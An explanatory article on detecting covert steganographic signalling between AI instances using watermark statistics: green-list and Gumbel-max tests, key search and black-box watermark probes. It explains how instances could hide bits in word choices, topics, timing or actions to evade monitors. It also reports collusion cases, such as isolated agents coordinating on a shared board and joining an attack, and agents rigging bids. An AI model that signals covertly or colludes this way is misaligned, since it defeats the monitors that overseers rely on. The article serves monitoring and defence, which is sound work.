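# Using watermark detection statistics to find covert signalling between AI instances

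## What is covert signalling between AI instances, and what must a test for it show?

An AI instance is one running copy of a model, with its own prompt and history. Covert signalling between instances happens when one passes information to another inside outputs that look ordinary, so that a monitor who reads them does not notice. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators now run hundreds or thousands of instances of one language model at once. One way to oversee these instances is to read what they write, and a hidden channel would defeat that oversight. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography, and testing a text for such a message is called steganalysis. One possible source of tests is watermarking. A developer watermarks a model's text by placing a faint statistical pattern in it, so that anyone who holds a secret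 key can recognise the text later.

### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, split each step in two. The model first computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

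The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Near zero, almost all of it goes to the top-scoring token, and higher values spread it more evenly. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A common method takes a random number u between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, and outputs the first token at which the running total passes u. Suppose the candidates after "The weather is" are "sunny" (0.5), "cold" (0.3) and "mild" (0.2). If u is 0.62, the total reaches 0.5 and then 0.8, so the output is "cold". A random number generator produces the values of u from a starting number called the sampling seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same text, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs.

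A sender can hide a message in the draw. It takes u from the lower half of its range to send a 0, which gives "sunny", and from the upper half to send a 1, which gives "cold" or "mild". A receiver who can recompute the probabilities can then work out the bit from the word. If the payload (the hidden message, measured in bits) looks like a string of random 0s and 1s, "sunny" still appears 50% of the time, "cold" 30% and "mild" 20%, just as they would with no message. How much the sender can hide depends on entropy, meaning how uncertain the next token is. When one token has a probability of 0.99, the sender can hide almost nothing in that choice.

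Someone who controls the server can manipulate how tokens are randomly sampled, which is the attack Rinberg and colleagues study. An instance normally can't control the sampling, so to signal through its wording it would have to shift the token probabilities, for example by following a rule from its prompt or one it learned in training.

Two instances of one model share its weights, the numbers set by training, but by default they do not share a prompt, a memory or a secret key. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, call information in the weights global knowledge and information in the input local knowledge. To open a hidden channel, sender and receiver must agree on a set of possible messages, a way to encode them and a way to decode them, without discussing any of this in front of the monitor. A private instruction to both would supply that agreement.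 Without one, each instance has to arrive at the same choices using the weights they share.

Independent copies of a model can agree on a good deal without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models open-ended questions, such as to name a city, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as an independent copy. The copies matched 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When the reward was for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. But naming the same city is much easier than settling on the same cipher, and Tan and colleagues note from other studies that agreement weakens when the target is one exact steganographic scheme. A convention stored in the weights also has a drawback for the signallers, because a monitor with access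 to the model can query another copy with the same weights.

### The prisoners' problem

The usual model of covert signalling is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if she can read them all, and she will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious, so they must hide the plan in letters that seem to be about something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides the scheme into three procedures. The first generates a key that both prisoners hold. The second, embedding, takes the key, the secret message and the correspondence so far, and produces an innocent-looking text. The third, extraction, uses the key, that text and the same correspondence to recover the message.

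In the AI version of Simmons's prisoners' problem, the sender and receiver are AI instances, and the warden is a monitor, which can be a person, a program or both. Motwani and colleagues distinguish passive monitors, which only read messages, from active ones, which can also insert messages or alter an agent's state. They also allow for a monitor that can look inside each agent and simulate it. Simmons's warden had no such ability, but an operator may have an exact copy of each instance and can give it the same message any number of times.

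### Hidden message, response, collusion

"These two agents are signalling" can mean that a text contains a hidden message, that a receiver acts on the message, or that the agents are colluding, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A simulated market in Denamganaï (2026), *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, illustrates the difference between a hidden message and a response to it. Two sellers have a private code: if one seller's remark about the market begins with S, the other should hold its asking price, and if it begins with L, the other should lower it. Evidence of a hidden message would come from the remarks, for example if their first letters differed from what an honest seller would write. Evidence of a response has to come from the second seller. Denamganaï rewords the remark to change its first letter but not its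 meaning, and checks whether the second seller's price moves more than that of an uninvolved agent in the same position. Neither result establishes collusion, which is coordination that harms others or defeats a rule. Establishing collusion requires showing what the sellers were coordinating on, and whom it hurt or which rule it broke. Denamganaï therefore presents the method as a detector of private channels, not of collusion as such.

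A hidden pattern in a text does not by itself show that AI instances are colluding, because a developer's own watermark is such a pattern. Instances can also collude without hidden wording, and this has already happened on a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to post on a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who found the board could read much of what they wrote.

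Tan and colleagues built a small version of this kind of incident. Copies of one model take a quiz under a rule against sharing, and each has only some of the answers in its notes. The copies can communicate only through a wiki with no search and no list of pages, so a copy has to type a page's exact title to find another's answer. Averaged over five models, the share of missing answers that copies got right after reading another copy's page rose from 17% with 2 copies to 56% with 128. The answers were written on the pages as plain figures, so a test for hidden messages in the wording would have had nothing to find.

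Agents have a reason to hide their coordination when coordinating helps them reach their goal and being discovered brings a penalty. Motwani and colleagues show that these two conditions are enough to make secret collusion the most rewarding strategy, without assuming that the agents intend to deceive anyone.

### Where the signal can sit

AI instances can hide a signal in the wording of a message, in the choice of what to say, or outside the text. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a procurement platform on which agents of competing suppliers secretly fix who wins each round. The agents could encode the few bits they need in the phrasing of a bid, its timing, or the order of their queries, without making any single bid look wrong.

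Denamganaï offers a practical way to tell whether a signal is carried by a text's wording or its content. A perfect paraphrase removes a signal that depends on the exact words but keeps one that depends on the meaning. It would remove the first-letter code, but not a code in which mentioning the weather means "bid high". The signal would also survive in the oldest example in computer security, in which a program that handles a customer's confidential data also writes the bill and hides some of the data in the exact amount. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) takes this example from Butler Lampson's 1973 work.

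Tests on tokens, including watermark detection tests, check a message's wording by adding up slight oddities over many word choices. A signal sent through the choice of topic may involve only one decision per message, which leaves little to add up, and a signal sent by delaying a message changes no tokens at all. These other channels often carry little information, but Schroeder de Witt argues that agents with enough shared understanding can use even a tiny channel to send the most damaging fact, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, which takes only one bit.

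### What a statistical test can establish

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation we want to rule out, is that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses with a probability of about 0.03. This probability is the one-sided p-value, called one-sided because it counts only an excess of heads. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common unfair coins are.

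A monitor has to fix a rule in advance, such as flagging any coin that lands heads 59 or more times in 100 tosses. This rule flags about 4.4% of fair coins, which is its false-positive rate. Its power is the share of crooked coins it flags, and this depends on how crooked they are. The rule flags about 62% of coins that land heads 60% of the time, but only 24% of those that land heads 55% of the time. With 1,000 tosses and a cut-off that keeps the false-positive rate just under 5%, the power against the 55% coin rises to about 93%. An unflagged coin may therefore be fair, or the test may have had too little power to detect its bias.

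For text, the null hypothesis is that the messages follow the cover distribution, which is the probability that the sender would produce each text if it hid nothing. Ghanem uses this null hypothesis with a fixed false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, and labels it "no collusion". That label is too strong for a test of the messages alone, because agents can collude openly in messages that still follow the cover distribution, and an innocent watermark can make messages depart from it.

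A cheat could also make the coin favour heads on some tosses and tails on others, following a secret list with equal numbers of each. The number of heads in 100 tosses would then be close to 50, so counting heads wouldn't reveal the bias. But someone with the list could count how often the tosses matched it. They would find about 60 matches in 100, which again gives a p-value of 0.03.

### Why watermarks suggest themselves

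A watermark detector uses a list of this kind. In the scheme of *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a key marks part of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the detector counts the favoured tokens. It returns only yes or no, so a watermark amounts to a one-bit hidden message. Cryptographers call this "zero-bit", as in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), and use "L-bit" for watermarks that carry a message of L bits. Rinberg and colleagues place watermarking and steganography on one spectrum and suggest thinking of steganography as repeated watermarking. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) describes a direct way to do this, in which a watermarked stretch of text stands for 1 and an ordinary stretch for 0. Conversely, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes many watermarking schemes as essentially steganographic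 schemes that hide a message in one block of text after another.

Watermarking differs from steganography in two ways. First, watermarks are designed to survive editing, which reduces how much information they can carry. Rinberg and colleagues put even the highest-capacity schemes of this type at about one bit per block, where a block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. If the text will arrive unchanged, steganography can hide nearly as many bits as the text has entropy. The second difference is more awkward for a monitor: a watermark's detector belongs to the people who placed the mark, and they have the key.

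### What the monitor knows

The methods a monitor can use depend on what it has access to. It is best placed when it has the signallers' own key. It can then run their reading procedure, or count agreements as with the secret list, and even a slight bias will be detectable in a long enough text.

A monitor with the model but no key can compute each token's probability and test whether the text looks like a random sample from the model. In the weather example, "sunny" should come up half the time, so the monitor can catch a clumsy sender who uses it far more often, but not the careful sender, who keeps every word at its proper frequency. The result also depends on the prompt the monitor gives the model. If the prompt includes the secret instruction, the model's probabilities will already reflect the code, and the coded text will look normal.

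A monitor that knows the sampling randomness, as well as the model and the prompt, can check the output much more precisely. It knows that u was 0.62 and the output should have been "cold", so "sunny" is a mismatch even though it was the most likely word. Rinberg and colleagues base their defence on this comparison, which exposes a rigged draw. They exclude the case where leaking information is the model's intended behaviour, because an honest rerun would produce the same leak.

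Often the monitor has only the text. Ghanem considers this the realistic case when agents belong to different organisations that cannot inspect each other's models, though such a monitor may also see tool calls and timing. The monitor must then learn what innocent text looks like from another source. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for the reasoning that models write before answering, because to collect a sample of innocent reasoning, someone must already be able to tell which reasoning hides nothing.

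## How does a watermark detector decide that a text is marked?

Like the owner of the secret list in the coin example, a watermark detector counts agreements and compares the total with the total expected by chance. Schemes differ in what they count as agreement, but in each scheme below the detector can calculate the expected total without knowing the language, the model or the prompt.

### Counting green tokens

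In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the software that runs the model hashes the previous token and the key before it draws each new token. The resulting number looks random but is always the same for the same token and key. It seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, with a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities as usual, and draws the next token.

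Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. Suppose that after "The weather is" the word "cold" has a probability of 0.30 and is green, while "sunny" and "mild" are red. The probability of "cold" then rises to 0.76. The boost matters much less when one token is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 after "Barack" and is red, its probability falls only to 0.93, even if every alternative is green. A cruder version bans red tokens, so with half of all keys a model using it could never write "Barack Obama".

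To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it and counts the green tokens. An author who doesn't have the key will hit the green list with a fraction γ of tokens on average, whatever the text is about. If G of the T tokens are green, the test computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, not the temperature, and z is unrelated to the token scores zᵢ in the earlier formula. The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

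If γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 128 green tokens therefore has z = 28/7.07 = 3.96. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00004, so roughly one unmarked text in 25,000 would score this high. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the green count in unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in coin tosses, and that this gives the exact p-value. Here it is about 0.00005.

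Marked texts usually score much higher than unmarked ones. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* reports a trial with about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens each, written by a small open model with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z of 8.4. A cut-off of z = 4 caught 98.4% of them, with a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

These figures are valid only if each token has an independent chance of being green, which is false when text repeats itself. If the key makes "Obama" green after "Barack", an article that repeats the full name forty times contains forty green tokens that all result from one random assignment. The detector can avoid this by counting each distinct pair of tokens only once.

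### A random number for every token

Green lists change how often the model uses each word. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that leaves the probabilities as they were, now known as the Gumbel-max watermark. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe how it works. The key and the last few tokens generate a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software then outputs the token with the highest value of log(U)/P, where P is the model's probability for that token. This is also the token with the highest value of U^(1/P), which is easier to follow in an example:

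| Token | P | U | U^(1/P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| mild | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The output is "cold". Over many random sets of U, "sunny" is chosen 50% of the time, "cold" 30% and "mild" 20%, which matches the model's probabilities.

The detector looks up the U of each token in the text. In unmarked text these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the author chose the words without knowing their U values. In marked text they tend towards 1, because a high U made a token more likely to be chosen. Aaronson's test adds up −log(1 − U) over the text, so "cold" with its U of 0.80 contributes 1.61. In unmarked text each term has a mean and variance of 1, so the sum over T tokens has a mean and variance of T. For 200 tokens the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is about 14, and a cut-off of 234 flags 1% of unmarked texts.

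How far a marked text exceeds this depends on how much choice the model had. If k tokens are equally likely, the watermark picks the one with the largest random number, and its average score is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, which is 1.5 for two tokens and 2.9 for ten. A marked text of 200 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely words, would have an average total score of 300. If only one token is possible, the average score per token is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

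Schemes related to this one are now in commercial use. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, as several other providers were also planning to do. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed from Aaronson's idea. Text from a commercial model may therefore carry a keyed pattern even if it contains no covert signal. This does not affect a test for someone else's key, because independent keys generate unrelated numbers.

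### Choosing how to score the tokens

Li and colleagues put these tests into one framework, centred on the pivotal statistic. This is a score computed from a token and the key, and its distribution in unmarked text is known regardless of what the text says. Examples are U for the Gumbel-max watermark and a token's colour for the green list. The framework assumes that the author of an unmarked text wrote it without using the key, and that the keyed numbers behave like fresh random draws.

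A detector can apply any transformation to a pivotal statistic, add up the results and still set a cut-off with the right false-positive rate, but the choice of transformation affects the test's power. Li and colleagues measure this effect with an efficiency rate R. As the number of tokens T grows, the share of marked texts that the test misses shrinks roughly like e^(−RT). With R = 0.01, every extra 100 tokens would divide that share by about 2.7.

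The difficulty is that R depends on the model's probabilities, which the detector doesn't have. Even a detector with full access to the model usually lacks the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore assume only that no token has a probability above some cap, 1 − Δ, and look for the score with the best R in the worst case. The worst case puts as much probability as the cap allows on as few tokens as possible. For Δ = 0.1, that means one token at 0.9 and another at 0.1. The best score for this case is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each U would be in marked and in unmarked text:

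h(U) = log(U^(1/9) + U⁹)

Aaronson's score is less efficient than this, but it beats the other common choice, log U, when the cap is above about 0.82. In a sample of nearly 5,000 tokens from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, the most likely token had a probability above 0.82 at 57% of positions, which helps explain why Aaronson's score usually does better than log U in practice.

Someone still has to choose Δ. Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, avoids a single choice by averaging the likelihood ratio over many values of Δ and many ways of spreading the remaining probability. In a simulation that fitted the rule's assumptions, with 5,000 marked texts of 700 tokens and a false-positive rate of 5%, Ma's rule missed 7 texts (0.14%), while the best earlier score missed 31 (0.62%). But on the output of two real language models, the best earlier score generally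 separated marked from unmarked text better than Ma's rule did.

A more useful result for a monitor is that wrong assumptions about marked text reduce the test's power but don't change its false-positive rate, because that rate depends only on the key. This no longer holds if the keyed numbers stop behaving like fresh random draws, for example because the same context keeps recurring or the hash function is poor. Ma's ratio can also be updated token by token, which suits a monitor that watches a continuous stream.

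### Looking at the whole distribution

A sum can hide a pattern if, for example, a text has too many values of U near 0.9 and too few near 0.95, because the two may nearly cancel. Goodness-of-fit tests compare the whole set of values with the distribution expected in unmarked text. The chi-squared test, for instance, divides the range into equal bins and checks whether the counts differ too much from the expected ones. With ten bins, each bin should hold about 20 of the U values from 200 unmarked tokens.

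He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, tried eight goodness-of-fit tests on the Gumbel-max, SynthID and inverse transform watermarks. The inverse transform watermark is ordinary sampling, except that the key shuffles the order of the tokens and supplies the random number u. The detector checks whether u and the token's place in the shuffled order are closer than chance would explain. The study left out the green list because its score has only two values, so the count of green tokens already contains everything a goodness-of-fit test could use.

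They generated text with three open models from 1,000 documents and set every test to a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of marked texts missed at 400 tokens. "Best sum" is the best result among earlier tests that add up scores.

| Scheme | Temperature | Best sum | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.3 | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.7 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Inverse transform | 0.3 | 27.1% | 3.6% |
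| Inverse transform | 0.7 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| SynthID | 0.3 | 44.4% | 10.4% |
| SynthID | 0.7 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

He et al. attribute the large gains at a temperature of 0.3 to repetition. Models repeat themselves more at low temperatures, and a repeated phrase produces the same keyed numbers again, so the same values pile up and distort the distribution. When the researchers removed the repeated values from 200-token texts, the goodness-of-fit tests lost some power and did about as well as the sum-based tests.

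Unmarked text from a model at low temperature also repeats itself, so its values would pile up even though the key had no influence on the words. He and colleagues checked false positives on 1,000 texts by people and found rates between 0.4% and 1.5%. A monitor of AI instances can't rely on those rates, because it has to tell marked model text from unmarked model text. It would need to drop the repeats or measure how often the test flags unmarked model text.

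### Why predictable text gives little evidence

Watermarks work poorly in predictable text, because the key can only influence a choice between continuations and predictable text leaves hardly any choice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives the examples of "The quick brown fox" and the opening of a standard loop in a computer program, which almost any writer, human or machine, will finish in the same way.

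The paper makes this precise with a measure called spike entropy. For a set of token probabilities p, it is

S = Σ p / (1 + cp)

where the constant c depends on γ and δ and is about 0.76 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. With those settings the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the average S. When one token is certain, S is 0.57 and the bound gives 50% green, no more than in unmarked text. When the probability is spread over very many tokens, S approaches 1 and the bound approaches 88%. The passages in the trial had an average S of 0.807, which predicts at least 142 green tokens out of 200. Most of the texts that the test missed were low in entropy, typically because the model was reciting something it had memorised. Among the three quarters of passages with the highest spike entropy, the test missed none.

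Code, forms and boilerplate contain long stretches of this kind. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) makes the same point about constrained tasks in general, where the instructions leave fewer acceptable answers than open-ended writing does. Even in ordinary chat, many words are almost predetermined. In Li and colleagues' ChatGPT-3.5-turbo sample, the top token had a probability of at least 0.999 at about 19% of positions.

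A detector can need much more text when the words are more predictable. If every token in a text is an even choice between two words, Aaronson's sum needs about 30 tokens for a 50% chance of detecting the Gumbel-max watermark at a 1% false-positive rate. If the two words instead have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it needs about 2,400 tokens. This 12-fold drop in entropy raises the required length 80-fold because the excess score grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance fluctuations grow with its square root. Halving the excess per token thus requires about four times as much text.

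Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, found that a different score can do better in theory. In the 0.99 and 0.01 example, much of the evidence comes from the rare word, which is usually chosen only if its U is extremely close to 1. Lattimore's score, 1/√(1 − U) with a ceiling, gives such values more weight than Aaronson's logarithm does. For text like this, the length needed for detection grows roughly as 1/entropy, compared with 1/entropy² for Aaronson's test. In brief trials on real language, however, Lattimore's score did slightly worse than Aaronson's.

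Lattimore also gives a minimum text length for any detector, even one that knows the model's probabilities, if the watermark leaves those probabilities unchanged. To keep both false positives and misses at or below 1%, a detector needs at least 3.2/H tokens, where H is the average entropy per token in natural units. This comes to 58 tokens in the 0.99 and 0.01 example, and no length is enough if the entropy is zero.

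Code often mixes forced tokens with a few free choices, such as the name of a variable. Suppose 99 of every 100 tokens are forced and the other is an even choice between two words. Aaronson's sum would then need more than 200,000 tokens, because the forced ones add noise and no signal. A detector given the free positions could ignore the rest and would need about 3,000. Lattimore suggests using a small model to guess which positions are free. As long as the guess for each position uses only the tokens before it, the false-positive rate stays exact, so poor guesses only reduce the detector's power.

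Some recent watermarks deliberately reduce how much the key determines each token. Under the Gumbel-max scheme, the key and the preceding tokens fix each choice completely, so the same prompt keeps producing the same answer. *TextSeal2* (2026) describes a scheme that leaves part of the choice to ordinary randomness, and proves that this limits the evidence available to a detector. If a watermark preserves the model's probabilities, the evidence per token, measured as relative entropy, can't exceed the entropy that the key removes. A rival scheme called textGrain also keeps some randomness and uses Aaronson's sum for detection. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) shows that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max once people have edited the text.

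Commercial detectors are far from certain to detect a watermark in a short text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Because an unflagged text may still be marked, Lattimore's detector returns either "watermarked" or "unknown".

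### From tokens to actions

The same tests work on anything an agent chooses from a list, including its actions, which matters when a monitor can't see the agent's text. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park et al., 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed only the agent's final actions and hid its reasoning and intermediate tokens. A token watermark has little effect on such a record, because it mostly changes how the agent phrases a decision, not which decision it makes.

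*Agent Guide* (2025) applies the green-list idea to behaviour. At each step the key marks some available actions as favoured, and the software makes the agent more likely to choose them. The detector counts how many favoured actions the agent chose and computes a z-score. In a simulated social network, the score exceeded the threshold for every type of agent tested, with few false positives.

An and colleagues had much less success with this method when they ran it with three small open models on three benchmarks, covering tool use, household tasks described in text, and a simulated Reddit. The z-scores ranged from −2.17 to 1.83, about what unmarked behaviour would give. This does not refute the original result, because they used different tasks and were testing a competitor to their own method. It does suggest that the watermark needs favourable conditions. *Agent Guide* also ties each set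 of favoured actions to the step number, so a single missing log entry misaligns every later step with the key.

An and colleagues' own method, SeqWM, uses the agent's last three actions to determine which actions to favour next, much as the green list depends on the previous token. It draws eight sets of favoured actions at each step, and the more sets an action belongs to, the more likely it becomes. SeqWM's z-scores in the same nine combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 2.53 to 11.44.

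These scores do not come from the textbook z-test, which assumes that an agent's actions are independent of each other. An agent that has just opened a file will probably read it next, and an agent stuck in a loop repeats the same few steps. The textbook formula therefore underestimates how much the count varies by chance, and the test flags too many unmarked agents.

They solve this by scoring the same sequence of actions again with 1,000 random wrong keys. If the agent did not use the true key, that key is like any other random key, so its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The p-value is the share of all 1,001 keys, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true key. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.001, which SeqWM reached in eight of the nine combinations. The ninth, on the simulated Reddit, had a p-value of 0.010.

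This method would also handle the repetition that causes problems for goodness-of-fit tests, because any loops or stock phrases in a text are also present when the detector scores it with the wrong keys. A monitor can use the method with any score, on tokens or actions, without working out how the score behaves in unmarked text.

### What a monitor could do with the signallers' key

These tests work the same way regardless of who placed the pattern or why. If two instances signal by favouring the green tokens of a private key, and the monitor finds the key and the rule for using it, perhaps in a shared file, the monitor can run the green-list test unchanged. The null hypothesis is that the instance wrote without using that key, and the chance level is still γ, whatever the instances were discussing. If γ is 50% and 55% of the tokens are green, z is only 1.4 after 200 tokens but reaches 7.1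 after 5,000.

The test may need a small change to detect a signal that carries a longer message. If a stretch of marked text stands for 1 and a stretch of ordinary text for 0, the total count of green tokens still rises above chance. But the instances could also favour green tokens to send a 1 and red tokens to send a 0, and the two can cancel out. For example, ten blocks of 50 tokens, five with 35 green tokens and five with 15, contain 250 green tokens out of 500, so z is zero. The monitor can instead compute z for each block, square it and add up the results. The sum here is 80, while ordinary text would average 10.

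The exact chance level also depends on the key being random. The two sellers who signalled with the first letter of a remark had a code, but no random key. Remarks about a market might often begin with S for innocent reasons, such as a mention of sales or supply. A monitor that knows the code knows which letters to count, but to judge whether there are too many S's, it also has to know how often an honest seller's remarks would begin with S.

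## What can be tested without the signallers' key?

The green-list test can't detect signalling when it is run with the wrong key. Suppose half the vocabulary is green under any given key (γ = 0.5), and two instances favour the green tokens of a private key so that 64% of their tokens are green. A different key splits the vocabulary independently of theirs, so each token they wrote has probability γ of being green under that key. The green count over T tokens then averages γT, as it does in unmarked text, and the test flags the signallers no more often than anyone else. An and colleagues relied on this when they used 1,000 wrong keys to measure the chance level for agents' actions.

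Company detectors have the same limitation. Anthropic says its key can't show whether another provider's AI wrote a text, even if that provider also uses watermarks. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks. The detector for those watermarks would not pick up a private code in any of these models' outputs.

### Trying every possible key

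A monitor could try to find the key by testing candidates one by one. With 64% of tokens green, the average z under the right key is

z = (0.64T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.28√T

With a single candidate key and a cut-off of p = 0.001, the monitor needs a z-score of 3.1, which the average coded text reaches at about 120 tokens. A monitor testing more keys needs a stricter cut-off, because about 1,000 out of a million wrong keys would pass this one by chance. Dividing the cut-off by the number of keys keeps the chance of any false match at or below 0.001.

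| Keys tried | p-value needed | z needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.1 | 120 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 | 460 |
| All 128-bit keys | 3 × 10⁻⁴² | 13.6 | 2,350 |

At these lengths the monitor has about a 50% chance of recognising the right key when it tests it. A few pages of text would be enough to pick out one key from all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. If only 55% of the tokens were green, it would take about 18,000 tokens, which is still a modest log. The monitor would therefore be limited by computation rather than data, since a machine that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

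A search is more promising if the key is easy to guess. Two instances that never received a private key might well settle on a common word or a famous number, so a monitor could ask other copies of the model to suggest keys and test every suggestion. The monitor would also have to guess the rule for using the key, such as how many previous tokens determine the green list. It would need to test each combination of rule and key, but testing a thousand times as many combinations requires only about 170 more tokens of text.

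### Looking for the side effects of a key

A fixed key also leaves traces in a model's behaviour that a tester can look for without knowing the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of this kind for each of three families of watermarks. The tester only needs to send prompts and read the answers.

The first test looks for a bias that depends only on the last few words, as in green-list schemes. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3" with a random word from a list of four fruits, and repeats this with ten different verbs and nine different digits. If the key makes "apples" red after a run of 3s, the model will choose apples less often after 3s, whatever the verb.

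The test then works as follows:

1. The tester collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of verb and digit, and notes how often the model chose the fruit that is most common overall.
2. It converts each frequency p into log(p/(1 − p)) and arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each verb and a column for each digit.
3. It flags the values that lie unusually far above or below the middle value of their row.
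4. For each digit, it counts the high flags and the low flags and keeps the larger count. The test statistic is the largest of these nine counts minus the smallest.
5. It shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is a cautious estimate of how often a shuffled grid gives a statistic at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling the grid simulates the null hypothesis that the digits have no effect on the choice of fruit. If that hypothesis is true, flags should line up in particular columns no more than they do in a shuffled grid.

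The second test measures how varied the model's answers are. Some watermarks take their random numbers from a long secret list and start each answer at a random point in it. The same prompt and starting point always give the same answer, so a list of 256 numbers allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt. The tester asks the model 1,000 times to continue "This is the story of" and counts the distinct answers of 50 tokens. An unmarked model should give nearly 1,000. A model using a list of 256 numbers would give about 251, and one using a list of 2,048 would give about 791.

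The third test uses a cache, a record of contexts the watermark has already used. Some schemes switch the watermark off when a context recurs, because using the same keyed numbers twice would distort the word frequencies. The tester asks the model to copy a long random string and then pick one of two fruits. After the first answer the string is in the cache, so the next 75 answers to the same prompt show the model's natural preference. The tester then collects 75 more answers, making sure the cache is empty before each one, for example by waiting long enough. If the two sets favour different fruits, the model probably has a watermark with a cache.

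Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models at a significance level of 5%. The variety test detected its type of watermark in every run. The cache test's detection rate ranged from 56% to 100%, depending on the model and the watermark. On the five Llama and Mistral models, the context test detected the watermark in at least 94% of runs for 37 of the 40 combinations of model and settings, and its lowest rate was 54%. On Qwen2-7B, it never detected the watermark under two of the eight settings, and the paper's tables give conflicting results for Yi1.5-9B. On unmarked models, the context test gave a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, and the other two in at most 10%. At November 2024 prices for GPT-4o, the context test would have cost about $2.43 and the others less than 30 cents each.

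In 2024 the researchers also ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no evidence of a watermark in any of them. Google published SynthID-Text later that year. When the researchers added it to an open model, Gemma-7B, the context test detected it easily.

### A harder trial on a commercial model

Now that companies watermark their models, researchers can try these tests on a real product with undisclosed settings. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran ten versions of the context test on Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic says this model's text carries a watermark, but none of the ten versions detected one.

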